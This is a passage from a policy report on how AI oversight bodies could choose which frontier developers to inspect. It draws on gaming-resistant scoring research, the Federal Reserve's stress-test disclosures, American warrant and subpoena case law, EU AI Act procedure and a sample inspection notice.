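The researchers compared a standard rule with one that allowed for gaming. They assumed that changing a habit by *x* units costs a person ½*cx*², where *c* is higher for habits that are harder to change. If the rule pays *b* per unit, the person gains most by changing the habit by *b*/*c* units, which raises the payment by *b*²/*c*.

The standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and the researchers estimated *c* for texts at 0.035. The model predicts that a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week and raise their payment by 4.5 cents. The new rule deducted only 0.107 cents per text, so the model predicts about three fewer texts and a gain of 0.3 cents. Cutting the weight by 73% cuts the distortion in the payment by 93%, while the input still contributes some information.

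Some people are better at gaming a score than others, so researchers can't correct for gaming by subtracting the same amount from everyone's score. Björkegren and colleagues estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their habits twice as easily as someone at the 10th. Among AI developers, the difference between a laboratory with a large policy team and a start-up is probably greater.

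The next table shows the typical gap between what each rule paid people and what it should have paid them, averaged across all the characteristics.

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Built to expect manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the new rule instead produced an error only 9.3% higher than that of the undisclosed standard rule, a 59% smaller increase. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of roughly 11% to 35% for the standard rule and 1% to 18% for the new one. The new rule performed about 11% worse when disclosed than when kept secret.

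The usual alternative is to keep a rule secret and retrain it as people adapt. In the paper's simulations, retraining did almost as well as the new rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For one of the two characteristics simulated, it eventually did worse than never retraining. A regulator that revised its criteria once a year would need about four years to reach the best point.

The volunteers were playing for about $10, while staying off an inspection list could save a developer in breach more than €200 million in expected penalties. The 9.3% figure is therefore a poor forecast for AI oversight, but the principle of giving less weight to whatever is easy to fake still applies.

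An oversight body can't measure *c* by paying developers to falsify safety data, but it could ask people who know the work to estimate it. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how much Kenyans would change each habit for money. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, building the rule on these guesses substantially improved its simulated performance for one characteristic and made little difference for the other. Former laboratory staff could probably estimate how many days it would take to fake each input to a risk score.

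### How the Federal Reserve opened its stress test

The best-documented case of a financial authority giving up secrecy is the Federal Reserve's stress test. Each year the test estimates how much capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. Since 2020, a bank that loses more in the test has had to hold more capital. For example, a bank whose capital ratio falls from 12% to 9% and whose planned dividends equal 0.5% must hold a buffer of 3.5%.

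For years the Federal Reserve disclosed only part of its stress-test method. It published the recession scenario every February, and from 2019 it also gave some information about the structure of its models and listed their main variables. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a memo by Federal Reserve staff (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that banks needed more detail to work out how a change in their business would affect their capital requirement.

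When the Federal Reserve first proposed the 2019 disclosures, it warned that banks that knew its models fully might change their business in ways that improved their results without reducing their risks. They might also buy similar assets, which would make the whole system more fragile, or copy the Federal Reserve's models instead of developing their own.

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced it would seek public comment on its stress test models, and industry groups representing banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs sued it the same month. A plaintiff accused it of violating due process and the law on how federal agencies make rules, in a statement in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, later regretted that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according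 to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

#### What the Federal Reserve published

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve put the equations, variables and coefficients of its bank stress test models on its website. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) also proposed that it publish the models every year and invite comments on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. The staff memo counts a change as important if it could move any bank's capital ratio in the test by 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1.

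Aiken and colleagues expected disclosure to improve the models, help banks plan and increase confidence that the test is fair. One risk they gave is a "model monoculture", in which banks and their regulator all use the same model and miss the same dangers. A bank that has read the equations also knows where the test is lenient, and the second risk they gave is that dangers could build up in those areas while public consultation delays changes to the models.

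The second risk would be worse in AI, where a new danger can appear within months. An AI oversight body that promised to consult on its criteria would need an exception for emergencies, when it could change the criteria first and explain afterwards.

The Federal Reserve approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that they largely follow the proposal. From 2028, banks' requirements will also depend on the average of two years' results. The dissenter, Michael Barr, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the stress test and the banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, would stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses.

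It is too early to know whether banks will game the published models. Public comments have already led to two provisions of the final framework, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*.

Two details of the reform make gaming harder. Under the proposal, the test uses banks' accounts from 30 September and the scenario comes out for comment around 15 October, so a bank that dislikes the scenario can no longer change those accounts to suit it. Banks with large trading businesses will also face two imaginary market crashes each year. Only the worse result will count, and a portfolio that looks safe in one crash may do badly in the other.

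An AI oversight body could copy this timetable. It could collect developers' incident logs and test results as they stood on 30 September, publish that year's criteria in October and choose whom to inspect in November. Developers could still prepare for the following year if the criteria stayed the same.

The Federal Reserve's decision is only a partial precedent for publishing a selection model in full, because supervisors don't use the stress test to choose which banks to examine. A bank that games the test may hold too little capital, but supervisors will still visit it, whereas a developer that games a selection model may escape inspection altogether.

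### A secret tax formula and a partly public school model

American tax law protects the IRS's scoring formula from disclosure. In the 1970s Susan and Philip Long used the Freedom of Information Act to seek data from the random audits the IRS based it on. Congress responded in 1981 with an amendment that lets the Treasury withhold its standards for choosing which returns to audit, and the data behind them, if it determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. The amendment overrides any other law that might require disclosure.

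Secrecy works better for choosing tax audits than for most tasks. A taxpayer who knew the formula could quickly invent a deduction that it would miss, and the IRS audits fewer than one in 100 individual returns a year, so hardly anyone sees enough results to infer the formula. The IRS publishes audit rates by income level, but taxpayers still had no means of discovering the racial disparity in audits that Elzayn and colleagues found using confidential tax records. A regulator that keeps its criteria from the public should therefore still show them to somebody outside the team that uses them.

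Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, has disclosed more about the model that helps it decide which schools to inspect first. According to its public methodology note, a machine-learning model first assesses schools using data such as exam results, staffing records and parents' survey answers, and an experienced inspector then reviews a wider range of information. The note does not give schools a formula for calculating their own scores.

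Schools can do less than taxpayers with knowledge of how a selection model works. The easiest honest way to improve exam results is to teach better, although some schools push weak pupils out before the exams, which Ofsted condemns. Ofsted also inspects most schools every few years, so a flattering score mostly just delays a school's inspection. An AI oversight body could likewise disclose more with less risk of gaming if it visited every frontier laboratory regularly and used its model only to choose the order of visits and the claims to test.

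### What to disclose, to whom and when

Karanicolas (2024) proposes a case-by-case test in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Under this test, an agency should withhold information only if releasing it would clearly harm enforcement and that harm would outweigh the public interest. At a minimum, the agency should publish its assessments of the risks of using the system.

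The test works best on one part of the model at a time. Publishing the weight on incident counts would probably harm enforcement, but publishing the weight on repair times would probably help it, so a regulator has no good reason to make a single disclosure decision for the whole model. The table suggests when each group could see each part.

| Part of the model | Public | Developer | Its outside counsel | Independent auditor |
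|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and data sources | Before first use | Before first use, with its own data to correct | As the developer | Before first use, with all the data |
| Feature families, such as "security record" | Before first use | Before first use | As the developer | Every feature, before use |
| Error rates | Yearly, as totals | Yearly, as totals | As the developer | As inspections close, by type of breach |
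| Share drawn by lot | Before each year's draw | After an inspection, whether the lot chose it | As the developer | Attends the draw |
| Weights on inputs that are cheap to fake | After the regulator replaces them | As the public | During a legal challenge, in confidence | Before use |
| Other weights | Before use | Before use | Before use | Before use |
| Cut-offs | After the regulator replaces them | As the public | During a legal challenge, in confidence | Before use |

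Letting a developer check the data that the regulator holds on it would catch most clerical errors. The regulator could show the developer all of this data, including data that the model doesn't use, so that the developer learns little about which features the model uses.

If the regulator announced that it finds nine in ten missing documents but only one in five security failures, developers would know which breaches were least likely to be caught. The regulator could instead publish the total number of inspections and breaches, with separate counts for targeted and random inspections, and give the error rates for each type of breach to the auditor.

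Disclosing the share of inspections chosen at random reassures developers that nobody picked them out of spite. It could weaken deterrence if they had overestimated their odds of being inspected. With only six inspections a year, they would probably work out the odds anyway, so the regulator would lose little by publishing them.

The hardest decision is whether to disclose the weights on inputs that are easy to fake. The regulator could publish the old weights after replacing them, but if the new weights are nearly the same, developers could infer them from the old ones. Before each release, the auditor could check how many of this year's six choices the old weights would have predicted, and the regulator should delay publication if the number is five or more.

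The regulator can keep the selection model's weights secret for now and still prove later that it didn't change them to suit itself. Before choosing which developers to inspect, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint, which is a short code computed from a file containing both the weights and a long random number. Nobody can recover the weights from the code, but once the regulator releases the file, anyone can recompute the code and check it against the published one.

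Outside counsel may need to see the selection model's weights sooner, to challenge a selection for a client. (A developer's legal right to reasons and to its file is a separate matter.) What a lawyer learns from the weights may then influence their work on another client's system card. American courts have dealt with a similar problem in patent disputes by temporarily barring lawyers who see a competitor's secrets from drafting patents in the same field. An AI oversight body could show counsel the weights on condition that they don't advise any developer on its safety reports until those weights are no longer in use.

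Cut-offs are more sensitive than weights because a developer that knows a cut-off can aim just below it. But if a developer can get below a cut-off only by becoming safer, the regulator should publish it in advance. For example, the regulator could announce that it will inspect any developer that takes more than 30 days to fix a serious security flaw. It would have to learn of flaws from the outsiders who find them, because a developer that reported its own flaws could choose when the 30 days began.

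## Meeting legal duties to the firm that is selected

A regulator can mostly decide how much of its selection model to publish, but it has legal duties to each developer it selects. Selection alone gives a developer almost no rights, because the developer has not yet had to do or lose anything. Once the regulator compels the developer to hand over documents or open a model to testing, the developer can usually demand a reason and ask a judge to review the demand. If the regulator then proposes a fine, the developer can also see the evidence and respond to it.

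| Moment | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | No notice or hearing | No notice or access to the file |
| Compulsion | A warrant or subpoena, with a chance of review before any penalty | A stated purpose, plus reasons for a model test; a court can annul a binding decision |
| Penalty | Notice of the charges and a hearing | Preliminary findings, access to the file, time to reply and court review |

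The selection model matters most when the regulator uses its compulsory powers, because the developer then wants to know why inspectors chose it over a competitor. When the regulator later decides whether to impose a fine, the issue is whether the developer broke a rule, and a high risk score doesn't prove that it did.

Coglianese's *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* finds that current American doctrines on due process, transparency, privacy and equal protection don't categorically bar agencies from using machine learning. The legal risk depends on how an agency uses it.

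### American warrants and subpoenas

No American AI regulator yet has the AI Office's power to test a developer's model. If Congress gave a regulator that power, its inspections would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes.

The modern law on inspections began with *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), in which the U.S. Supreme Court sided with a San Francisco tenant who had refused to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant. The court objected that, without a warrant, an occupant could not know whether the inspection was necessary, how far it could go or whether the inspector had authority. But it did not require evidence that the particular home broke the housing code. A city could get a warrant by showing that it followed reasonable standards, based for example on the time since the last inspection, the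 type of building or the condition of the area. On the same day, *See v. City of Seattle* applied these principles to business premises.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) is the leading case on choosing which firms to inspect. In 1975 an inspector from OSHA, the workplace safety agency, visited an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. The inspector said no and explained that the firm had turned up in the agency's selection process. Barlow refused to let him in without a warrant, and the court ruled for Barlow by five votes to three.

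The court also said OSHA could get a warrant by showing specific evidence of a breach, or by showing that it had chosen the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in each industry and how often it wanted to inspect. The court criticised OSHA's application for mentioning an inspection programme without describing it or explaining why Barlow's firm fell within it. An AI regulator would repeat the mistake if it told a judge only that its model had selected a developer. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the firm, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

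Documents are easier to obtain. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency can demand records merely because it wants assurance that a company is obeying the law, provided the demand is relevant and not too vague. But the company must have a chance to object. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court struck down a rule that let police demand a hotel's guest records on the spot and arrest an operator who refused. It said that a neutral decision-maker must be able to review such a demand before the operator faces a penalty. The police could meet this requirement with a subpoena, usually a simple form that an officer can issue without evidence of a breach, and a review would take place only if the hotel objected.

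An AI regulator could therefore demand a developer's test results without a neutral plan for selecting firms, but would normally need a warrant to enter the developer's offices without consent. Testing a model on the developer's own servers falls somewhere between these two cases, so a cautious regulator would prepare as if it needed a warrant.

#### Closely regulated industries

Inspectors can enter some businesses without a warrant because the owners expect close supervision. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a car junkyard, the U.S. Supreme Court set three conditions for these inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspections without warrants must be necessary, and the law must make them certain and regular enough to replace a warrant. The law meets the third condition by telling owners to expect inspections for specific purposes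 and by limiting inspectors' discretion.

In *Patel*, the U.S. Supreme Court counted only four industries it had put in this group: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Frontier AI is much newer than most of these, but age alone doesn't decide whether an industry belongs. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the court looked mainly at how pervasive and regular the regulation was. It thought the result would be absurd if a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify.

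Frontier AI probably doesn't qualify for this exception now, because American law mostly requires developers to disclose information. It might if Congress required licences and regular inspections. Even then, a secret risk score would fit the exception badly. The Los Angeles rule failed partly because it left police free to choose which hotels to search, whereas the law upheld in *Dewey* required at least four inspections of each mine a year. A fixed schedule of visits to every frontier laboratory would be easier to defend.

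### What a neutral plan must contain

*In the Matter of Industrial Steel Products Co., Inc* (1988), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, is the best guide to whether a risk score could count as a neutral plan. OSHA had ranked industries in each state by working days lost to injury and illness. It took 90% of the firms on each year's inspection register from the top of the high-hazard list. It drew the other 10% at random from low-hazard and non-manufacturing firms, so that those firms also had a reason to obey the rules.

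Local officials could add or remove firms only for listed reasons, such as their size or a recent inspection, and other removals needed approval from senior officials. If a firm's own records showed a below-average injury rate, inspectors normally skipped the full inspection, but they still fully inspected every tenth firm in case it had falsified its records.

Two steel companies challenged their warrants. One argued that the plan wasn't neutral because firms near the bottom of the ranking would never be inspected. If Louisiana had 1,400 high-hazard firms, and OSHA listed the top 300 each year and then exempted them for two years, it would keep returning to the same 900 firms and ignore the other 500. The court replied that rankings change as injury rates change. In Texas, the injury rate in one company's industry had risen from 7.0 to 8.9 in a year.

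The company also complained that OSHA's list for its industry had only 42 Louisiana firms, while a state directory had 93. The court accepted that OSHA needed a national directory to apply the same plan everywhere. The companies suggested that officials might have added or removed firms unfairly but did not show that they had. OSHA did not have to give the judge the full list, because sworn statements explained how it had compiled the list and chosen these companies.

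An AI regulator's inspection plan should state its safety purpose, its criteria and data sources, the order of inspections, the share of inspections chosen at random, and how often the regulator wants to inspect each kind of developer. It should also list the permitted exceptions and who can approve them. The warrant application has to show how the plan led the regulator to select the developer.

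#### Whether a risk score could count

A risk score could probably count as a neutral criterion, since OSHA's injury ranking was already a simple risk score. This is an interpretation of older cases, because no American appeals court appears to have ruled on a machine-learning score. Judges do accept selection by computer. In *National Engineering Contracting Company v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, the court upheld a warrant after a computer at the University of Tennessee had chosen construction sites at random, but the company had not disputed that the criteria were neutral.

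A score that rises when a developer criticises the regulator would fail a requirement for neutral criteria, however consistently a computer applied it. A language model can also score the same document differently each time, so an official could keep running it until it ranked the company they wanted to inspect first. The regulator should fix the settings in advance, run the model once and save the output.

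The Fifth Circuit said that OSHA could give a judge a coded list to hide the names of its other targets. With only 30 AI developers, a code would hide very little, because anyone could recognise the one with the most users or the largest model. A regulator would therefore have to ask the judge to keep the list sealed.

#### Whether retraining would undermine the plan

The Fifth Circuit's acceptance of changing lists doesn't settle whether a regulator may frequently retrain a selection model, because retraining changes the criteria as well as the order of firms. When OSHA's injury figures changed, only the order did.

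Retraining becomes a problem if officials can see the results and choose which version to use. Suppose each new version has a 20% chance of selecting a particular developer as one of the six to inspect. If officials train ten versions and the selections are independent, the chance that at least one version selects that developer is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real versions would be more alike, which would lower the figure, but officials could still get the result they wanted while claiming to follow the model.

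The regulator can prevent this by writing the retraining rules into the plan. For example, the plan could require the regulator to retrain the model once a year on a set date, with data from a set period, and then freeze the new version before anyone sees the ranking. If the regulator retrained the model after every inspection, it would need to save the exact version used for each choice. A judge might accept that, but would have more to check. After an emergency, the regulator could inspect based on specific evidence and leave the model unchanged.

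### When the public must be able to comment

In 1997 OSHA tried to use the threat of inspection to get employers to do more than the law required. It planned to inspect about 12,500 dangerous workplaces by the end of 1999. Employers could cut their chance of inspection by 70% to 90% by joining a "cooperative compliance" programme. To join, they had to address hazards that no regulation covered and generally follow voluntary standards and suppliers' safety advice. According to Relias Media's *DOL defends partnership program in court*, OSHA invited 12,000 employers and 87% accepted.

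The D.C. Circuit cancelled the scheme in *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Labor* (1999) because OSHA had not let the public comment on it first. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, agencies must generally publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but this doesn't apply to procedural rules or general statements of policy. OSHA argued that both exceptions covered its scheme because no employer had to join.

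The D.C. Circuit looked at the scheme's practical effect. An inspection can last for weeks and cost an employer as much as a fine, so the scheme pressured employers to meet standards that Congress and OSHA had never made compulsory. It was also more than a statement of policy, because OSHA had already decided to inspect every employer that stayed out. The court suggested that OSHA would have had a better case if it had merely let employers replace an official inspection with an equivalent one of their own. It left OSHA free to reissue the scheme after taking comments.

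The ruling doesn't mean that every inspection plan needs public comment. In *United States Department of Labor v. Kast Metals* (1984), the Fifth Circuit had treated an ordinary OSHA plan as procedural. After the 1999 decision, Labor Secretary Alexis Herman said that OSHA would keep targeting the most dangerous workplaces, according to Relias Media's *OSHA program finally dies in federal court*. OSHA has continued to publish targeting plans. A later one covers workplaces with high or rising injury rates, some with low rates and a random sample of those that did not report, according to Fisher Phillips' *OSHA's Updated Site-Specific Targeting Inspection Plan Just Took Effect*.

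An American AI regulator would face this problem if its risk score rewarded safety measures that the law doesn't require. If hiring an outside tester lowered a developer's chance of inspection from 25% to 24%, a court might see this as an ordinary use of information about risk. If it lowered the chance from 100% to 20%, developers would have little choice but to hire one, and the regulator should invite comments before using the score.

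The European Commission's promise to send fewer information requests to companies that sign its Code of Practice would raise the same question under American law. The answer would depend on how much the promise changed a company's odds of receiving a request and whether the Code required more than the AI Act does.

Publishing the weight on outside testing would give developers a stronger incentive to hire testers, but it would also make the selection model look more like a rule. A regulator that wants to publish its criteria should take comments on the whole plan, including how it will retrain the model, so it doesn't need a new consultation every time a weight changes.

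### Proving selective enforcement

A developer that thinks officials chose it out of spite will find this very hard to prove in an American court. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants in a crack cocaine case pointed out that the defendant was black in all 24 similar cases that a public defender's office had closed in one year. The Supreme Court held that this did not even entitle them to see the prosecutors' records, because they had not shown that prosecutors had spared people of other races in a similar position.

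Companies also struggle to challenge being singled out. In *Moog Industries v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958), a car-parts company objected that an order to stop its pricing practices would hurt it while competitors carried on. The Supreme Court let the commission decide when the order should take effect. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the court compared some official decisions to those of a police officer who can stop only one of many speeding drivers. The driver who is stopped can't claim unequal treatment just because the officer had no particular reason to pick them, but could if the officer picked them because of their race or religion.

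A developer alleging discrimination would need more evidence than a striking pattern of inspections. Suppose ten of the 30 developers are foreign, and five of the regulator's six inspections go to them. A lottery would send at least five to foreign developers less than 1% of the time. But if the regulator had ranked developers by how many required documents they had failed to file, and the foreign developers were missing more, a court would probably see no discrimination. The developer would need to find a domestic competitor that was missing the same documents but that the regulator had not inspected.

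A written plan makes it easier for a developer to challenge its selection, because the developer only has to show that officials departed from the plan, not that they acted out of spite. In the steel case, the Fifth Circuit said a court should examine the lists if a company proved that officials had added or removed firms arbitrarily.

European courts, too, won't let a company that broke EU competition law escape a fine just because the Commission took no action against a competitor.

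### What the European Commission has to disclose

The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to tell a developer that it has been selected or to show it a risk score. A request for information under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose. A request to test a model under Article 92, which is more intrusive, must also give reasons.

The European Commission's implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, deals mainly with the later stages of a case. The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings, so a developer may have to open its model to testing before it has any right to see the Commission's file. Under the regulation, the developer gains that right only when the Commission sends its preliminary findings, which set out the suspected breach before any fine is imposed.

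The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can ask for an extension before the deadline, but must give reasons. It receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information removed.

The developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the documents on the file without these redactions, except in rare cases where disclosure would do too much harm. The developer must name these advisers in advance, and they can't be its employees. They can't tell the developer what they read or use it for another purpose. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, the Commission must be told. The advisers have a week to ask for a version of a document that the developer can read.

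#### Whether advisers could see the selection model

Even these advisers have no right to see the Commission's internal documents, or those of the Scientific Panel and national authorities. The regulation doesn't mention selection models, and no court has yet interpreted this exclusion.

On its most natural reading, the exclusion covers the model's weights, a developer's score and staff notes about the ranking, because officials produce them for their own use. The Commission's 2005 notice on access to competition files supports this reading. It treats internal documents as neither incriminating nor exculpatory, since they are not part of the evidence the Commission can rely on.

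The exclusion for internal documents probably has limits. If the Commission used a risk score as evidence of a breach, the developer could argue strongly that it needed to see how the model produced the score in order to defend itself. The Commission can avoid this by using the score only to decide what to investigate. Material from outsiders, such as an incident report or a cloud provider's bill, also doesn't become an internal document just because the model used it. If it is on the file, the ordinary rules on access and redaction should apply.

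EU judges can go further than the regulation and order the Commission to produce internal documents in exceptional cases, if the company provides serious evidence that this is necessary. A developer could hardly provide such evidence about a selection model it has never seen, unless a leak or an auditor's report revealed that officials had changed the ranking.

### What competition cases say about reasons and grounds

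Competition law is the closest EU precedent, because the Commission has made surprise visits to companies for decades. It must state the subject and purpose of an inspection, and it must have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it arrives.

The Commission doesn't have to show the company its grounds for suspicion when inspectors arrive. In *Hoechst* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission must clearly state the suspected facts it wants to investigate, but need not share all its information. In *Roquette Frères* (2002), the court said that a national judge who authorises the use of force can require the Commission to explain its grounds for suspicion, but can't insist on seeing the evidence in its file.

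EU judges can check the evidence for an inspection afterwards. In 2012 the General Court partly annulled an inspection of the cable maker Nexans because the Commission had ordered a search covering high-voltage and other cables but had grounds to suspect a breach only for high-voltage ones. In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled inspections of French supermarket groups because the Commission had not properly recorded the interviews with suppliers that led to its suspicions. An AI regulator should therefore save the data and the version of the model behind each choice before the inspection, since it may have to defend the choice years later.

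Courts can also annul demands for information. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a long questionnaire to a cement company because the Commission's reasons for sending it were too short, vague and generic. The Commission had already been investigating for more than two years and could have been more precise. The AI Office may therefore be able to give less precise reasons in its first request to a developer than in later ones.

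A high risk score would be a weak ground for a competition inspection. Even if half the developers with that score turned out to be in breach, a judge would want to know which breach the Commission suspected and what facts pointed to it. The facts that raised the score, such as a missing test, would be much more useful than the score itself.

#### Whether the AI Office can choose by lot

The Commission can't choose firms for competition inspections at random, because it must first suspect a breach. But Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request information it needs to assess compliance and doesn't mention suspicion, so the Commission could probably choose the recipients of a first letter by lot. It would still have to state the purpose of the request and keep its questions proportionate.

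Article 92 allows model tests on two grounds, insufficient information and systemic risk, and a lottery alone doesn't fit either. The Commission might argue that random tests are a way of investigating systemic risk, but it would be safer to choose developers by lot, send them Article 91 letters, and test the models of those whose answers are insufficient. In the United States, a lottery may be the easiest plan to defend, because nobody can use it to single out an enemy.

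### What European courts have said about opaque scores

Three European judgments deal directly with secret or automated scoring. All of them concern people rather than companies.

The first is about SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined records from many agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government kept the risk indicators and the model secret, partly because people might change their behaviour if they knew them. It had no duty to tell people the system had flagged them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state could use new technology against fraud, but they could not check how this system worked or whether it discriminated. The state did not appeal.

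The second, the Court of Justice's 2022 ruling in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), concerned software that checks airline passengers against criteria for terrorism and serious crime. The underlying directive required authorities to set the criteria in advance. The court held that this requirement ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. It also warned that an opaque program could make it impossible to understand why someone was flagged, which could deny that person an effective legal remedy.

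The court held that a passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to sue, but that the authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If the passenger does sue, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger must be able to do so too, unless state security is at risk.

The third is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by a scoring company. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the scoring company claimed that the explanation would reveal a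 trade secret, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would decide what she could see.

#### Which parts could help a company

An AI developer can't use the third judgment directly, because it rests on the General Data Protection Regulation, which protects only natural persons. The SyRI ruling also depends on people's privacy. Companies have some protection under Article 8 of the Convention. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a tax authority had interfered with three companies' rights by demanding a copy of their shared server, but found enough safeguards to justify the demand. The case supports protecting companies against intrusive searches, but it is much weaker support for a right not to be scored in secret.

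The airline ruling is more useful. Its ban on self-learning criteria comes from a directive about passengers, so it doesn't bind an AI regulator. But the right to an effective remedy, in Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, also protects companies.

In *Berlioz* (2017), Luxembourg had fined a company for refusing to answer some questions in a tax inquiry that France had requested. The Court of Justice held that the company could challenge the order to answer, and that the judge must be able to see the French request behind it. The company was entitled to learn only whose taxes France was investigating and for what purpose. By analogy, a judge reviewing the decision to inspect an AI developer might see the selection model, while the developer received only the main reasons for the decision. No court has yet applied the ruling to a selection model.

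### A notice to a selected developer

An oversight body could give most of these reasons without revealing how to cheat its selection model. The following notice is for an invented developer in the EU whose AI model the body wants to test. The notice includes more than the AI Act requires, especially on how the developer was chosen.

> To Example AI, 12 April 2027<br>
> Under Article 92 of the AI Act, we require access to your model Example-4 from 3 to 14 May to test whether it can help a person without training to make a biological weapon. Your safety report of January describes no such test, although your reports on the two previous models did. We asked you about this in February under Article 91, and your reply of 15 March contained no results. Our inspection plan for 2027 provides for six inspections, four of developers chosen by risk score and two of developers drawn by lot. We chose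 you by risk score, mainly because of the missing test. We fixed the model behind the score on 15 October 2026 and have not changed it since. An official reviewed and confirmed the choice. We have not found that you broke any rule. We need access through your programming interface, including to a version without safety filters. Two outside experts will take part. Their names are attached, and you can object if you doubt their independence. We also attach the data we hold about you, without the names of people who complained. Please tell us by 26 April if anything is wrong. You can ask for more time before the deadline if you give reasons. You can also ask the General Court to annul this decision within two months. If you refuse access, we can fine you up to 3% of your worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before any fine, we would send you preliminary findings, give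 you access to the file and allow you at least 21 days to reply.

Example AI learns from the notice what would have changed its position, much as the credit customer could learn how different data would have changed her score.

The regulator can leave several things out of the notice, as long as somebody else can check them.

| What the notice leaves out | Reason | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
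| Exact score, cut-offs and weights on inputs that are easy to fake | Developers could game them | An independent auditor, or a judge |
| Other developers' scores | They could reveal business secrets | An independent auditor, or a judge |
| Names of whistleblowers | They could face reprisals | A judge, if the case depends on them |
| Questions in the safety test | The developer could train its model on them | The outside experts |

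If a whistleblower's complaint raised the risk score, even a general reason for selecting the firm might identify the whistleblower. The regulator could then describe only the safety problem it wanted to investigate and give the rest to the judge.

A developer drawn by lot should get a different explanation. In its first letter, the regulator could say that it chose the developer by lot, who witnessed the draw and what it wants to know. If the developer's answers then led to a model test, the regulator would have to explain in the second notice what was missing from those answers, because the draw would no longer be the reason for its request.

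In the United States, the notice would also identify the warrant or subpoena and explain how to challenge it. For a surprise visit, inspectors could hand over the notice on arrival, after a judge had seen the plan and the reasons for choosing that developer.

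## Keeping the selection independent and publicly accountable

An inspection can meet every legal duty and still lack public acceptance. In *Man vs. Machine*, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023) tested the use of smart meters to enforce water-saving rules in Fresno, California. They randomly assigned households to automated enforcement or in-person inspections. Automated enforcement raised the share of households punished from 0.1% to 14% and cut violations by 17%. But complaints rose about twelvefold, and the programme ended.

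Punishments rose 140-fold, much more than complaints did, so people may have objected more to being caught than to being caught by a machine. An AI oversight body that still carries out six inspections a year wouldn't cause a similar surge, but it might if it also used a language model to send hundreds of automated questions. An opinion piece on the British political website ConservativeHome objects that AI removes the limits on time and staff that used to restrain regulators.

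Even with few inspections, people may suspect that officials steer the selection model towards companies they dislike, or that companies can influence how the model ranks them. They may also suspect that nobody outside the regulator can check for either problem.

### What people accept from a public algorithm

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked 1,198 people in the UK to read short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. Some described officials doing the work, and others described AI doing it with clear benefits. Reading about the benefits of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised people's sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

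Other participants read about the same benefits plus one drawback: the AI was hard to understand, hard to challenge or hard to give up. Their trust fell below the level for officials, and their sense of losing control rose to about 5.4. About two-thirds wanted the state to use less AI. But nobody read about the drawbacks of human officials, which might also have reduced trust. The experiment didn't test whether safeguards such as an outside audit would restore trust.

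#### Property values in Senegal

The property-tax experiment in Dakar measured accuracy, fairness and acceptance. Knebelmann and colleagues randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, to valuation by officials or by an algorithm. They then compared the results with certified assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties. An algorithm that combined satellite images with details entered by officials reduced the average error by 45%. Leaving out the officials' details increased the reduction to 56%, because officials had entered some of them wrongly.

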